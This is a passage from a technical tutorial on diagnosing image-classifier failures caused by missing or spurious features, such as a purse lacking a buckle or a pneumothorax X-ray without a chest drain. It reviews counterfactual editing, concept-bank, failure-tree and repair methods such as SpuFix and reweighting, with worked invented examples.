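The next step is to make an attribution map of the failed photograph that keeps negative values. The map should explain the margin between the correct and predicted classes because, as *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the prediction unchanged. It should be compared with maps of correctly classified images, since some negative attribution is normal. In the skin-lesion network, negative attribution already averaged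 927 for malignant images without a patch, and adding a patch raised the average to 1,469.

The next step is to remove the area the map marks as most negative. If the classifier then gives the right answer, that alone doesn't establish suppression. In *Seeing Why* (2026), which tested unusual optical and quantum image classifiers, removing the pixels that counted most against the true class raised accuracy from 73.0% to 97.3% in one classifier and from 56.3% to 94.0% in another. If removal corrects that many images, it is also necessary to check the unit itself and to remove an area of similar size elsewhere for comparison.

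The test is therefore whether removing something from the photograph restores the unit's activation. If it does, and removing the comparison area doesn't, the photograph contained a suppressing feature. If the margin improves only because the predicted class's logit falls, the removed object was evidence for the wrong class. If removing things never restores the activation, missing evidence is the better explanation.

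A photograph can contain a feature that lowers the activation and also lack one that raises it. In the invented network, a purse with a padded strap and no buckle has a value of −1.2 before the ReLU. Removing the strap raises the value to 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, and adding a buckle without removing the strap raises it only to 0.1. Someone who tried just one of these changes would conclude that the feature they changed hardly matters, but making both raises the activation to 1.3.

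## Testing a suspected missing feature by changing the image

Exemplars and synthesised images may suggest, for instance, that the network classified a purse as a backpack because the purse had no buckle. You can test this hypothesis by adding a buckle to the photograph and running the network again. But the pasted buckle also covers some leather, creates edges where it meets the original picture, and adds a shiny object that might affect the result for other reasons.

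### Adding, removing and comparing

To separate these effects, make two copies of the failed photograph. In one, x_f, add the feature. In the other, x_c, paste something of the same size in the same place that lacks the feature, such as plain leather from another photograph. The effect of the feature is then

[m(x_f) − m(x)] − [m(x_c) − m(x)] = m(x_f) − m(x_c)

where m is the margin of the correct class over the predicted one. A second control can test a rival explanation, such as "any shiny metal". These results are invented, using the purse network's earlier weights:

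| Version of the photograph | Activation of the buckle unit | Margin, "purse" over "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Plain leather pasted on | 0 | −0.4 |
| Metal disc pasted on | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Buckle pasted on | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Compared with the leather, the buckle raises the margin by 2.3 and the disc by 0.7. Both correct the answer, so the answers alone wouldn't distinguish the effect of a buckle from that of any shiny metal. The margins show that shiny metal accounts for at most part of the buckle's effect.

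The reverse test uses purses that the network classifies correctly. The tester makes two copies of each image, replacing the buckle with plain leather in one and with a buckle from another photograph in the other, so that both are edited in the same place. The copy without a buckle should have the lower margin. The network may still classify it as a purse, because a margin of 4.2 can fall by 2.8 and remain positive.

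Several results would count against the hypothesis:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The buckle unit responds, but the margin rises no more than with the leather | Adding a buckle doesn't help, so its absence probably didn't cause the error |
| The metal disc raises the margin as much as the buckle | The network responds to shiny metal, not to buckles in particular |
| The margin rises, but the buckle unit stays low | Buckles may help, but you have misunderstood this unit |
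| Removing buckles from other purses doesn't lower their margins | The network doesn't generally rely on buckles to recognise purses |

If neither the unit's activation nor the margin changes, the test is inconclusive, because the pasted buckle may be too small or too unlike a real one for the network to detect. It helps to try several buckles, and to check first that they activate the unit when pasted onto other purses.

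### Why removing things is harder than it looks

Removing a feature by painting over it in black can badly distort a network's predictions, as Jain, Salman and colleagues showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". It misclassified the photograph whether they covered the most important patches, the least important or random ones. Once they had covered a quarter of an image, the network's predictions generally had little to do with what was still visible.

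They also tested whether blacking out regions could show which explanation of a ResNet-50's answer was right. They covered regions marked as important by explanations of the ResNet-50 itself, a separately trained copy, and a different type of network, as well as regions chosen at random. All four sets changed the ResNet-50's answers about equally often, so without a control, a random guess about the important feature would have passed the test as easily as a good one.

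Vision transformers let you remove parts of an image more cleanly, because you can leave out patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, removing the patches selected by the transformer's own explanation changed its answers most often, while removing randomly selected patches rarely did. Retraining a ResNet on images with missing patches also reduced the problem, but it means testing a different network from the one that failed.

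When you remove part of an image, you have to fill the gap with something before a convolutional network can classify it. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, point out that blurring suits features that depend on fine detail, while an average colour is better at removing shapes and edges. Their program divides a photograph into segments and removes them one by one, choosing those that most change the network's answer. When it replaced two segments near a chihuahua's nose, the network classified the dog as a French bulldog. The nose was still part of the explanation when the program used other fills.

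One version of the program removes parts of the image until the network gives an answer you have chosen. For misclassified photographs, Vermeire and Martens suggest choosing the correct class, which reveals the parts that led the network away from it. On the misclassified purse, this could identify the padded strap but not the missing buckle, because the program cannot add anything to the image. To look for missing evidence, you could run it on correctly classified purses with "backpack" as the chosen answer and see whether it removes the buckles.

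### Patches suggested by an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used synthesised images to choose objects that would change a network's answer when pasted into a photograph. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception-V1 and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a plane with similar ones close together, divided it into a grid, and synthesised an image for the average activations in each cell. To compare two classes, they placed the images according to how much more each supported one class than the other.

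In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. The same units seemed to respond to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

A pasted patch can mislead by adding evidence for another class, as the larger baseball did and as happened in Hesse and colleagues' experiments. A bigger patch therefore isn't necessarily a stronger test of the same thing. If a large buckle made the network classify the image as "buckle", you would learn little about purses.

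The atlas also gave some idea of how strong an effect to expect. Noodles were more associated with "wok" than with "frying pan", but their image lay nearer the middle of the plot. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the patches in the other examples did.

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two-fifths of the images. When the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image, the rate rose to about half. That increase is a good reason to fix the patch's size and position before testing a suspected feature, because success after many tries is weaker evidence, as with Guo's crops.

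They also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't just hiding evidence for the original class. Noise is a reasonable control for that, but it can't show whether another round object would have worked as well as the baseball.

The demonstrations show that people can sometimes get usable hypotheses from synthesised images. Carter and colleagues caution that many comparisons don't suggest an effective patch, and that they tested only one network. They also added evidence for the wrong class to photographs, whereas a test for missing evidence adds evidence for the correct class. For example, if the network seems to rely on air tanks to recognise scuba divers, you would add a tank to a photograph of a diver that it had misclassified.

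### Swapping regions between two photographs

A patch for the misclassified purse can also come from a photograph of a purse that the network recognises. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to choose the patch automatically. The method takes a photograph that the network assigns to one class and a second, "distractor" photograph that it assigns to another. It then searches for regions to copy from the second into the first so that the network classifies the first photograph as the second class. For a missed purse, the distractor would be a correctly classified purse.

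The method swaps regions of the network's internal feature maps, which avoids visible seams. In a ResNet-50, the effect of a swap in the last feature maps is easy to calculate. Each map normally has 49 positions, and the penultimate activation is their average. Replacing the values h_j at one position with h′_j from the distractor therefore changes the margin by

(1/49) Σ_j (w_kj − w_pj)(h′_j − h_j)

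Suppose the swap replaces a piece of padded strap (strap value 14.7) with a buckle (buckle value 24.5). With the earlier weights, adding the buckle raises the margin by 2 × 24.5/49 = 1.0, and losing the strap raises it by 1.5 × 14.7/49 = 0.45. Only the 1.0 comes from supplying missing evidence. A successful swap can therefore make the buckle look more important than it is, and splitting the total change in the margin by unit shows by how much.

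The result also depends on which distractor you use, and the method may exchange parts that don't correspond, such as a handle for a buckle. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) address both problems by using several distractors and requiring the two regions to show the same kind of part. On three sets of images with similar-looking classes, their explanations were 27% more consistent in matching the same kind of part than a competing method's. The requirement could be a drawback when the whole part is missing, because a purse without a fastener has nothing to exchange for the buckle.

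### Searching a bank of concepts

You can also change the network's activations directly, which avoids editing a picture for every candidate. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, do this with a bank of named concepts such as "snow", "stripes" and "blurriness":

1. For each concept, collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't. Train a linear classifier to separate their penultimate activations. The direction that leads from "absent" to "present" is the concept's vector. The researchers began with 170 concepts and kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new images.
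2. Scale each vector so that adding it once means adding the largest amount of the concept seen in the training examples. Call the result c_i.
3. Search for scores s_i that correct the answer while changing as few concepts as possible, by minimising

L(y, t(φ(x) + Σ_i s_i c_i)) + α Σ_i |s_i| + β ‖s‖

Here φ(x) is the list of penultimate-layer activations, t is the last layer, and L is the loss for the correct class y. The two penalties keep the scores small and push most of them towards zero.

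4. After each step of the search, move any unrealistic score back within limits. The search may not add a concept that the photograph already shows, remove one that is absent, or exceed the largest amount seen before.

A large positive score means the image has too little of the feature, and a large negative score means it has too much. In the purse example, suppose the "buckle" vector adds 1.5 to the buckle unit and 0.2 to the leather unit. Adding the whole vector would raise the margin by 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 3.1, so a score of 0.1 would raise it by 0.31, from −0.2 to 0.11, and correct the answer.

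The limits matter when a class usually appears with one of two other things. In one experiment, the training photographs of dogs showed either water or a bed. When the classifier missed a dog in a picture that already contained water, a version without limits still selected water as a feature to add. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

### Tests with planted dependencies

To test whether the scores identify a real dependence, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to recognise five animals. In each classifier's training images, one animal always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. They then took 50 misclassified photographs of that animal without the concept and checked whether the concept was among the three with the highest scores.

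| Method | Companion among the top three | Typical rank of the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Full method, on a network without the planted dependence | 4% | 32.3 |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% | 4.6 |
| Each concept tested separately | 91% | 2.0 |
| Full method | 95% | 1.9 |

The low score on the control network shows that the method wasn't just listing things usually missing from such photographs. The combined search is only slightly better on average than testing concepts separately, but for dogs with chairs its rate was 98%, compared with 36% for separate tests. The comparison with CoCoX is less certain because the researchers had to write their own version of CoCoX.

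These results show that the method can find what a classifier depends on, but not that the companion's absence caused each error. The classifier trained on elephants with buildings misclassified 18% of elephants with a building in view and 28% of those without one. If the two sets of photographs were otherwise equally hard to classify, nearly two thirds of the errors without a building would have happened even with one in view. The method still listed "building" among the top three concepts for every error. The percentages come from only 50 photographs each, but they show why each photograph needs to be tested individually.

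The researchers also tested weaker versions of the planted dependence. When the companion appeared in only about 20% of the animal's training photographs, the method still found it in most scenarios.

The bank may not include the right concept. After the researchers removed the planted companion from the bank, the top five concepts for dogs with beds were "sofa", "dog", "bedclothes", "muzzle" and "headboard", from which you could guess the answer. For dogs with snow they were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight", and for cats with mirrors they included "headlight", "door frame" and "bathtub". You could not tell from these lists that the real companion was missing from the bank. Someone who believed the second list might add a mountain to the image, and would have to notice whether snow on its peak caused any improvement.

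This happens because related concepts have similar vectors. If "buckle" were missing from the bank, "shiny metal" could get a similar score by raising the same unit. Irrelevant concepts can also resemble useful ones. When Abid and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin diseases, it sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because the vectors for those concepts resembled relevant skin textures.

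A correction inside the network also can't show that you have named a feature correctly. Adding the "buckle" vector changes the margin by a fixed amount determined by the last-layer weights, whether or not a buckle in the photograph would produce that vector. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) reports an internal test of this kind on a latent whose top-activating images showed tower-like shapes in pictures of churches and petrol pumps. Weakening the latent's influence on the last layer lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps.

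The network seems to rely on this latent for some petrol pumps and to have other evidence for churches. To confirm that towers are responsible, you would still have to change the shape of a pump in a picture.

### Generating the changed photograph

A diffusion model can alter a photograph without visible seams, and can change things that are awkward to paste, such as the colour of a bird's feathers. Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, use one to produce a *counterfactual image*, a version of the photograph that the classifier assigns to a different class. For an error, the useful target is the correct class. The method works as follows:

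1. In a late layer, calculate how the target class's score would change with each channel, and select the channels with the largest effects.
2. Use only the gradient that passes through these channels to guide the diffusion model as it regenerates the photograph. Optionally, restrict each channel to the places where its gradient is strongest.
3. Show the result next to training patches that illustrate each selected channel, with a map of where it applies.

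In one example, VGG16, an older convolutional network, classified a photograph of a brambling as a junco, another small bird. According to the explanation, the photograph lacked the brambling's orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern and a grey-blue head, and the bird's head and beak looked too much like a junco's. So the error seems to have involved both missing evidence and evidence for the wrong class.

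Motzkus and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With 20 channels, the new image received the intended answer 82% to 85% of the time across three networks. An earlier diffusion method that used all channels reached 92% to 96% with the same targets. Restricting the channels makes the changes easier to follow but makes the answer harder to change. The selected channels' importance also changed much more than that of random channels, which suggests that the edits mostly affected the intended channels.

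The visible changes may not fully explain the new answers. For the last 50 steps of the diffusion process, the researchers removed the restriction and used the full gradient. They report that this did not perceptibly change the image's content but increased the rate of intended answers. Something too subtle to see must therefore have contributed to some of those answers.

The orange may have come from the diffusion model rather than the classifier, a problem that also applies to the generators used for synthesised images. To test the orange chest separately, you could recolour only the chest in two copies of the original photograph, one orange and one blue, and compare their margins. Region swapping takes all its new material from a real photograph, but it needs a suitable donor image. A diffusion model can change the bird's colour while keeping its pose, but it is harder to know what else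 it changed.

### Checks in methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods check more carefully why an edit changed a network's answer. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), Bender, Herrmann and colleagues trained a second network, from a different random start, to imitate the original, then tested whether the edited images changed the second network's answers too. If an edit changes only the original network's answer, it has probably exploited a quirk in that network's weights, as an adversarial example does.

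One test used a classifier of smiling faces with a planted copyright tag that tended to appear with one of the two answers:

| Method | Edits that changed the classifier's answer | Share of those that also changed the imitator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% |
| SCE, the new method | 94.0% | 100% |

DiME's edits often changed the classifier's answer, but about seven in eight of those changes didn't carry over to the second network. SCE avoids many such edits by searching on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, where small quirks have less influence. This may give it an advantage in a test that uses another imitation. SCE doesn't fully solve the problem, since on a vision transformer 66.5% of its edits changed the answer and only 63.9% of those changes carried over.

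*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes DiDAE, a method that changes one latent at a time. DiDAE adds or removes the latent's direction in the internal representation of a network such as CLIP, up to the highest or lowest value found in real images. A diffusion model then turns the result into a picture. Unlike Gu and colleagues' reconstructions, DiDAE can therefore introduce a feature that the photograph lacks. A change counts as a success only if the classifier under test classifies the new picture differently and remeasuring the chosen latent shows that it moved in the intended direction.

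The researchers tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. By browsing the top-activating images, they found a latent for trains, which were common in the photographs but did not explain how the classifier told the two types apart. When they instead ranked latents by their verified changes, they found that the classifier depended on rail tracks, with 40 such changes, and on graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as a spurious feature of freight cars.

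The edited pictures also showed that some latents had inaccurate names. The "tracks" latent turned out to represent a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. A latent automatically labelled "bin" changed the body of the car, though you could easily have rejected it as irrelevant from its name alone.

DiDAE's check confirms that the intended latent changed but not that the others stayed the same, so a picture with new tracks might also have a different sky. Comparing the edit with an equally large change to an unrelated latent would help, as would inspecting several pairs of pictures.

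Some recent tools are better suited to editing images than to diagnosing an existing classifier. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch named concepts on or off, but its classifier is part of the diffusion model. So to learn anything about another network's error, you would have to run the edited images through that network.

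General image editors can now add a buckle from a written instruction, but they may also change other things. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check for edits made by tools such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. The check finds the object that was meant to change, aligns the original and edited images to allow for slight distortions, and measures whether the changed pixels lie mostly within that object. If the background behind the purse changed, that would be a reason to discard the edit, even if the margin rose.

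Passing a photograph through a diffusion model can also change the classifier's output, even with no edit. The control is to regenerate the photograph unedited and compare its logits with the original's. In *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images, this left the logits almost unchanged. If regeneration alone raised the failed purse's margin by 1.5, a rise of 1.9 after adding a buckle would be little evidence that the buckle mattered.

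If you still have the purse, you can avoid digital editing by photographing it twice from the same position, once with a buckle clipped to it and once with a plain metal disc instead. These photographs have no pasted edges or generated details, so they test more fairly whether the network detects the buckle.

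## Finding other errors with the same cause and repairing the classifier

If clipping a buckle to the misclassified purse corrects the answer, you have explained that error. Whether the classifier needs repair depends on how many other purses it misclassifies for the same reason, and testing each by hand would take too long. It is quicker to start by looking for features that the misclassified photographs of a class tend to lack.

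### Growing a failure tree

Singla and colleagues do this with a small decision tree, which sorts photographs into groups by checking whether a feature is above or below a threshold. They fit the tree to predict whether the classifier will fail. For purses, the steps are:

1. Take every photograph labelled "purse" and record whether the classifier got it right.
2. Record the photograph's 2,048 penultimate activations in the robust model.
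3. Calculate how much each activation reveals about failure, and keep the 20 most informative features.
4. Fit a tree with at most three levels of splits to those features.
5. Pick out the groups in which failures are concentrated.

The measure in step 3 is *mutual information*. If a share p of the photographs fail, the uncertainty about whether a given photograph fails is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

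Suppose a feature splits the photographs into two groups, with a share q of them in the first, and the groups have error rates p₁ and p₂. The mutual information is the uncertainty that the split removes:

I = H(p) − [q H(p₁) + (1 − q) H(p₂)]

It is zero if both groups fail equally often.

Step 5 uses two numbers. The *error rate* of a group is the share of its photographs that the classifier gets wrong, and its *coverage* is the share of all the errors that fall in the group. You need both because four misclassified photographs of purses have an error rate of 100% but might cover only 1% of the errors, while the whole class covers every error without narrowing the search. In their tests, Singla and colleagues looked for groups with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the average and a coverage of more than 20%.

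Grouping photographs by label finds patterns in the misses, while grouping them by the classifier's answer finds patterns in the false alarms. When the ResNet-50 answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time overall and 32% of the time when a collar-like feature had a low value. Misses seem easier to describe this way. With a single split, the researchers found a group that met both thresholds in 60% of classes when they grouped by label, but in only 21% when they grouped by answer.

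### Working through the purse example

The tree splits the purse images at a buckle-like feature value of 0.3641. The classifier mislabels 41.79% of the images below that value, compared with 30.85% of all purse images, and these images account for 64.09% of the errors.

From these figures you can work out the size of the group. Its errors make up 0.6409 × 0.3085 = 0.198 of all the purse photographs, and they are 41.79% of the group, so the group contains

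0.198 / 0.4179 = 0.473

or about 47% of the purses. The other 53% contain the remaining 35.91% of the errors, which gives an error rate of

(0.3591 × 0.3085) / 0.527 = 0.210

An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so in round numbers:

| Buckle-like feature | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 615 | 257 | 42% |
| High | 685 | 144 | 21% |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 31% |

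If the purses in the low group failed only as often as the others, there would be 128 fewer errors. That is almost a third of the total, so the pattern is worth investigating. But it is only half of the errors in the low group, and the other half would presumably happen even with a buckle in view. The mutual information between the buckle feature and failure is about 0.04 bits, out of an initial uncertainty of 0.89 bits, so knowing the feature hardly helps predict whether a particular purse will fail.

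These figures still show only a correlation, measured with the robust model's features. When a purse is photographed from behind, for example, the flap and clasp may be out of view as well as the buckle.

Repeating the test with the buckle and the plain leather on a random sample from the low group, including purses that the classifier gets right, can show whether the buckle matters. If the buckle usually raises the margin much more than the leather does, the purses probably share a cause. New photographs are best for this test, because a split chosen as the best out of 2,048 features will look somewhat stronger on the photographs used to choose it.

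You would also have to repeat the search for each class. Hosseini and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between classes when the usual companion was absent.

### What practitioners made of the trees

The 14 Microsoft practitioners who described features for Singla and colleagues also tested the trees. In a one-hour session, each imagined being on a team that was about to deploy a robust ResNet-50 and wanted to know where it went wrong. They saw a tree with two levels of splits for each of two groups of images. The researchers had chosen the first group from a few whose features were easy to describe, so the results probably make the trees look slightly better than they are.

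The practitioners noticed several features that the network shouldn't use. One thought that a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector. Another concluded that the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. They also found legitimate features with too much influence, such as the face in a network that gave too little weight to a dog's legs and coat.

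Participants most often suggested collecting data to fix the errors. One wanted to check whether most of the tiger cats in the training set had green backgrounds and, if so, to add more varied photographs. Others suggested a larger network. Most participants said in a private survey that they found the method useful, but nobody in the study retrained a network, so we don't know whether their ideas would have worked.

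### The chest drain

Errors caused by the absence of an accompanying object can matter much more in medicine than in the buckle example. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

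In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a convolutional network trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC (also called AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5) for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without.

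Patients without drains need the classifier most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is usually out of danger. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure of 0.87 would not know that the classifier does worse on patients without drains.

A radiologist discovered the dependence by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, which made it possible to calculate the separate AUCs. This required someone who knew what a drain was and why it mattered, but it didn't require interpreting a unit or synthesising an image.

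The researchers also tried to find the pattern automatically. They clustered the pneumothorax cases by their activations and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method found almost no useful separation in a set of bone X-rays, so it can't replace looking at the errors.

### Later evidence on drains

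*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in networks trained on CheXpert, another large collection. The AUC was 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. On NIH-CXR14, the same networks scored 0.81 and 0.66.

*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a widely used X-ray classifier, did poorly on cases without chest tubes whatever the size of the pneumothorax. This counts against the explanation that classifiers miss untreated cases simply because those cases are smaller and harder to see. So do the data in Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, where 77% of the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces had a chest tube, compared with 71% of the largest quarter.

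This study tested eight large pretrained encoders, most of them made for medical images, on small pneumothoraces. With only a new last layer trained, the best encoder detected 96.7% of the cases with a tube, but none of the eight did better than guessing on cases without one. Training the whole network helped, but only to 72.0% for one encoder and 58.6% for another.

CLIP-style models also have this problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them without further training. Five did better on cases with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of precision and recall adjusted for how rare the disease is. CXR-CLIP did not, but this isn't reassuring because its AUC for pneumothorax on another collection was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

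*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) improved on the automatic search. The researchers compressed the penultimate activations to 128 numbers, clustered the X-rays with and without the disease separately, and ranked the clusters by how far the network's confidence was from the true label. This identified the drains as a source of error. It also helped explain why classifiers had performed differently on men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had drains, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers balanced the test set so that the same proportion of each sex had drains, the difference in AUC was no longer significant.

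They then found that heart monitor cables were an unreported companion of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst clusters. Cables were visible in 99% of the diseased cases that the network handled best and 50% of those it handled worst. Among patients without the disease, the figures were 10% and 95%. So the network apparently missed the disease in patients without cables and raised false alarms about patients with them.

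More recently, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained a new last layer for MedCLIP, a CLIP-like model for medical images, and obtained AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they had also divided the X-rays without a pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain. If each AUC compares patients within one group, the drain can't help to tell them apart, and the gap could be small even if the network relied heavily on drains.

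Their drain labels were also unreliable. A program had labelled the X-rays without a pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five that the researchers inspected. The human labels differ between studies too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set, but the figure is 63% according to the labels in the later study. The lower figure fits the original AUCs better. The reported overall AUC was 0.87. If all three AUCs used the same X-rays without the disease, the overall value should be the weighted average of the other two, which is 0.91 if 80% of the pneumothorax cases have drains and 0.88 if 63% do.

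### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

A hospital can count drains, so it can measure how much a classifier depends on them. To measure dependence on spurious features in ImageNet classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the features they had found with neural PCA. For each feature, they searched nine million photographs for those with the largest contribution from its neural PCA component, and kept 75. Each of these showed the feature without the class object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and at least two of four classifiers had assigned it to the class.

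The score for each class is an AUC. For hummingbirds, it measures how well the predicted probability of "hummingbird" separates real hummingbirds in ImageNet's validation set from the photographs of feeders alone. A classifier that ignored feeders should score close to 1. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes, but it was one of the four classifiers used to help select the photographs, so its score may be lower than it would be on a random sample of bird feeders. A ConvNeXt-L trained on the same 1,000 classes averaged 0.803, and one first trained on a larger set of classes averaged 0.910.

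To reduce the dependence, they propose SpuFix, which changes the logits without any retraining. If S_k is the set of spurious components for class k, and α_l(x) is the contribution of component l to the class's logit, the new logit is

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_(l in S_k) max(α_l(x), 0)

The repair raised the robust ResNet-50's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of the lost accuracy harmless, because in several validation photographs the object isn't visible and the network had been right only because of the companion.

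Applying SpuFix to another classifier involves finding the direction in that classifier's weighted activations that varies most closely with α_l over the training images of the class. The gains were smaller for these classifiers, partly because they started with higher scores. ConvNeXt-L rose from 0.803 to 0.819, and EVA-G/14 CLIP, the most accurate classifier in the main comparison, rose from 0.919 to 0.925.

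The formula does much less for missed objects. When an image has less of the feature than the class average, α_l(x) is negative, and SpuFix leaves negative values alone. This amounts to replacing α_l(x) with min(α_l(x), 0). Suppose a fifth of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, contributing 2 to the logit, and the rest contribute −0.5, so that the average is zero:

| Invented photograph | Rest of the logit | Feeder component | Original logit | Logit after SpuFix | Strongest other class |
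|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| Feeder, no hummingbird | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

SpuFix corrects the false alarm in the last row. The hummingbird without a feeder still receives the penalty of 0.5, and the network still misses it.

SpuFix never raises a logit, so it can help with a missed object only by removing a spurious contribution to the logit of the class that beat it. If the network had called the second hummingbird a "bee eater" partly because of a twig, and twigs were listed as a spurious feature for bee eaters, removing that contribution could correct the answer.

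You could instead remove the whole component, including its negative values. Every hummingbird in the table would then have a logit of 10, and the network would recognise the second one. Neuhaus and colleagues keep the negative values because they think these have a different meaning, and they don't test this variant. It would also raise the "hummingbird" logit for other photographs with negative values, which could cause new false positives.

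Spurious ImageNet wouldn't reveal much about such a change. Hummingbirds without feeders count towards the AUC because they are in the validation set, but the score doesn't show how often the classifier misses them. To measure that, you would need a matching set of photographs of objects without their companions. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) tested classifiers on both kinds of photograph, using everyday scenes where small objects such as a computer mouse often appear with larger ones such as a monitor. When the classifiers failed, they usually gave a higher score to the companion without the object than to the object without its companion.

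### Choosing a repair that helps the missed object

Other repairs differ in the same way, so it is worth checking how each would affect the classification of a purse without a buckle or a patient without a drain.

| Repair | Effect on an object without its companion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collect photographs of it | Teaches the network other evidence for the class | Such photographs may be rare or costly |
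| Give existing photographs of it more weight | Much the same, using only the examples you have | You need to know which photographs show the companion |
| Mask the companion during training | Turns ordinary photographs into examples without it | The network may learn to recognise the mask |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | Can raise its score if the encoder registers other evidence | Fails if the encoder doesn't register enough |
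| Apply SpuFix | None directly | The penalty for absence remains |
| Recalibrate each group separately | Raises its score | You need to know whether the companion is present in every new image |

#### Collecting and reweighting

To correct the ridgeback errors, Singla and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of dogs without collars. Adding purses without buckles may help less, because nearly half of the training purses already have a low value on the buckle-like feature. The network may rely on buckles because so few other classes have them, in which case photographs of buckles on belts, shoes and backpacks could help just as much.

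The same applies to reweighting. Giving the two groups of purses equal weight would multiply the low group by 1.06 and the high group by 0.95, which would change almost nothing. Breaking the link between companion and class requires balancing the other classes too.

The collection that Li and colleagues used for pneumothorax shows what this involves. If N is the number of X-rays and n_g the number in group g, a weight of N/(4n_g) gives each of the four groups the same total influence:

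| Group | X-rays | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with tube | 1,753 | 0.68 |
| Pneumothorax without tube | 626 | 1.90 |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | 266 | 4.47 |
| Neither | 2,113 | 0.56 |

Each untreated pneumothorax would count nearly three times as much as a treated one. The weakness is that the network might memorise the 266 X-rays in the third row, which would supply a quarter of the total weight.

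In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) describe a clinician telling a coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier. The training set had no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector to supply them. The agent then balanced the groups, added a penalty to discourage the network from encoding drains, and applied two general methods for reducing overconfidence.

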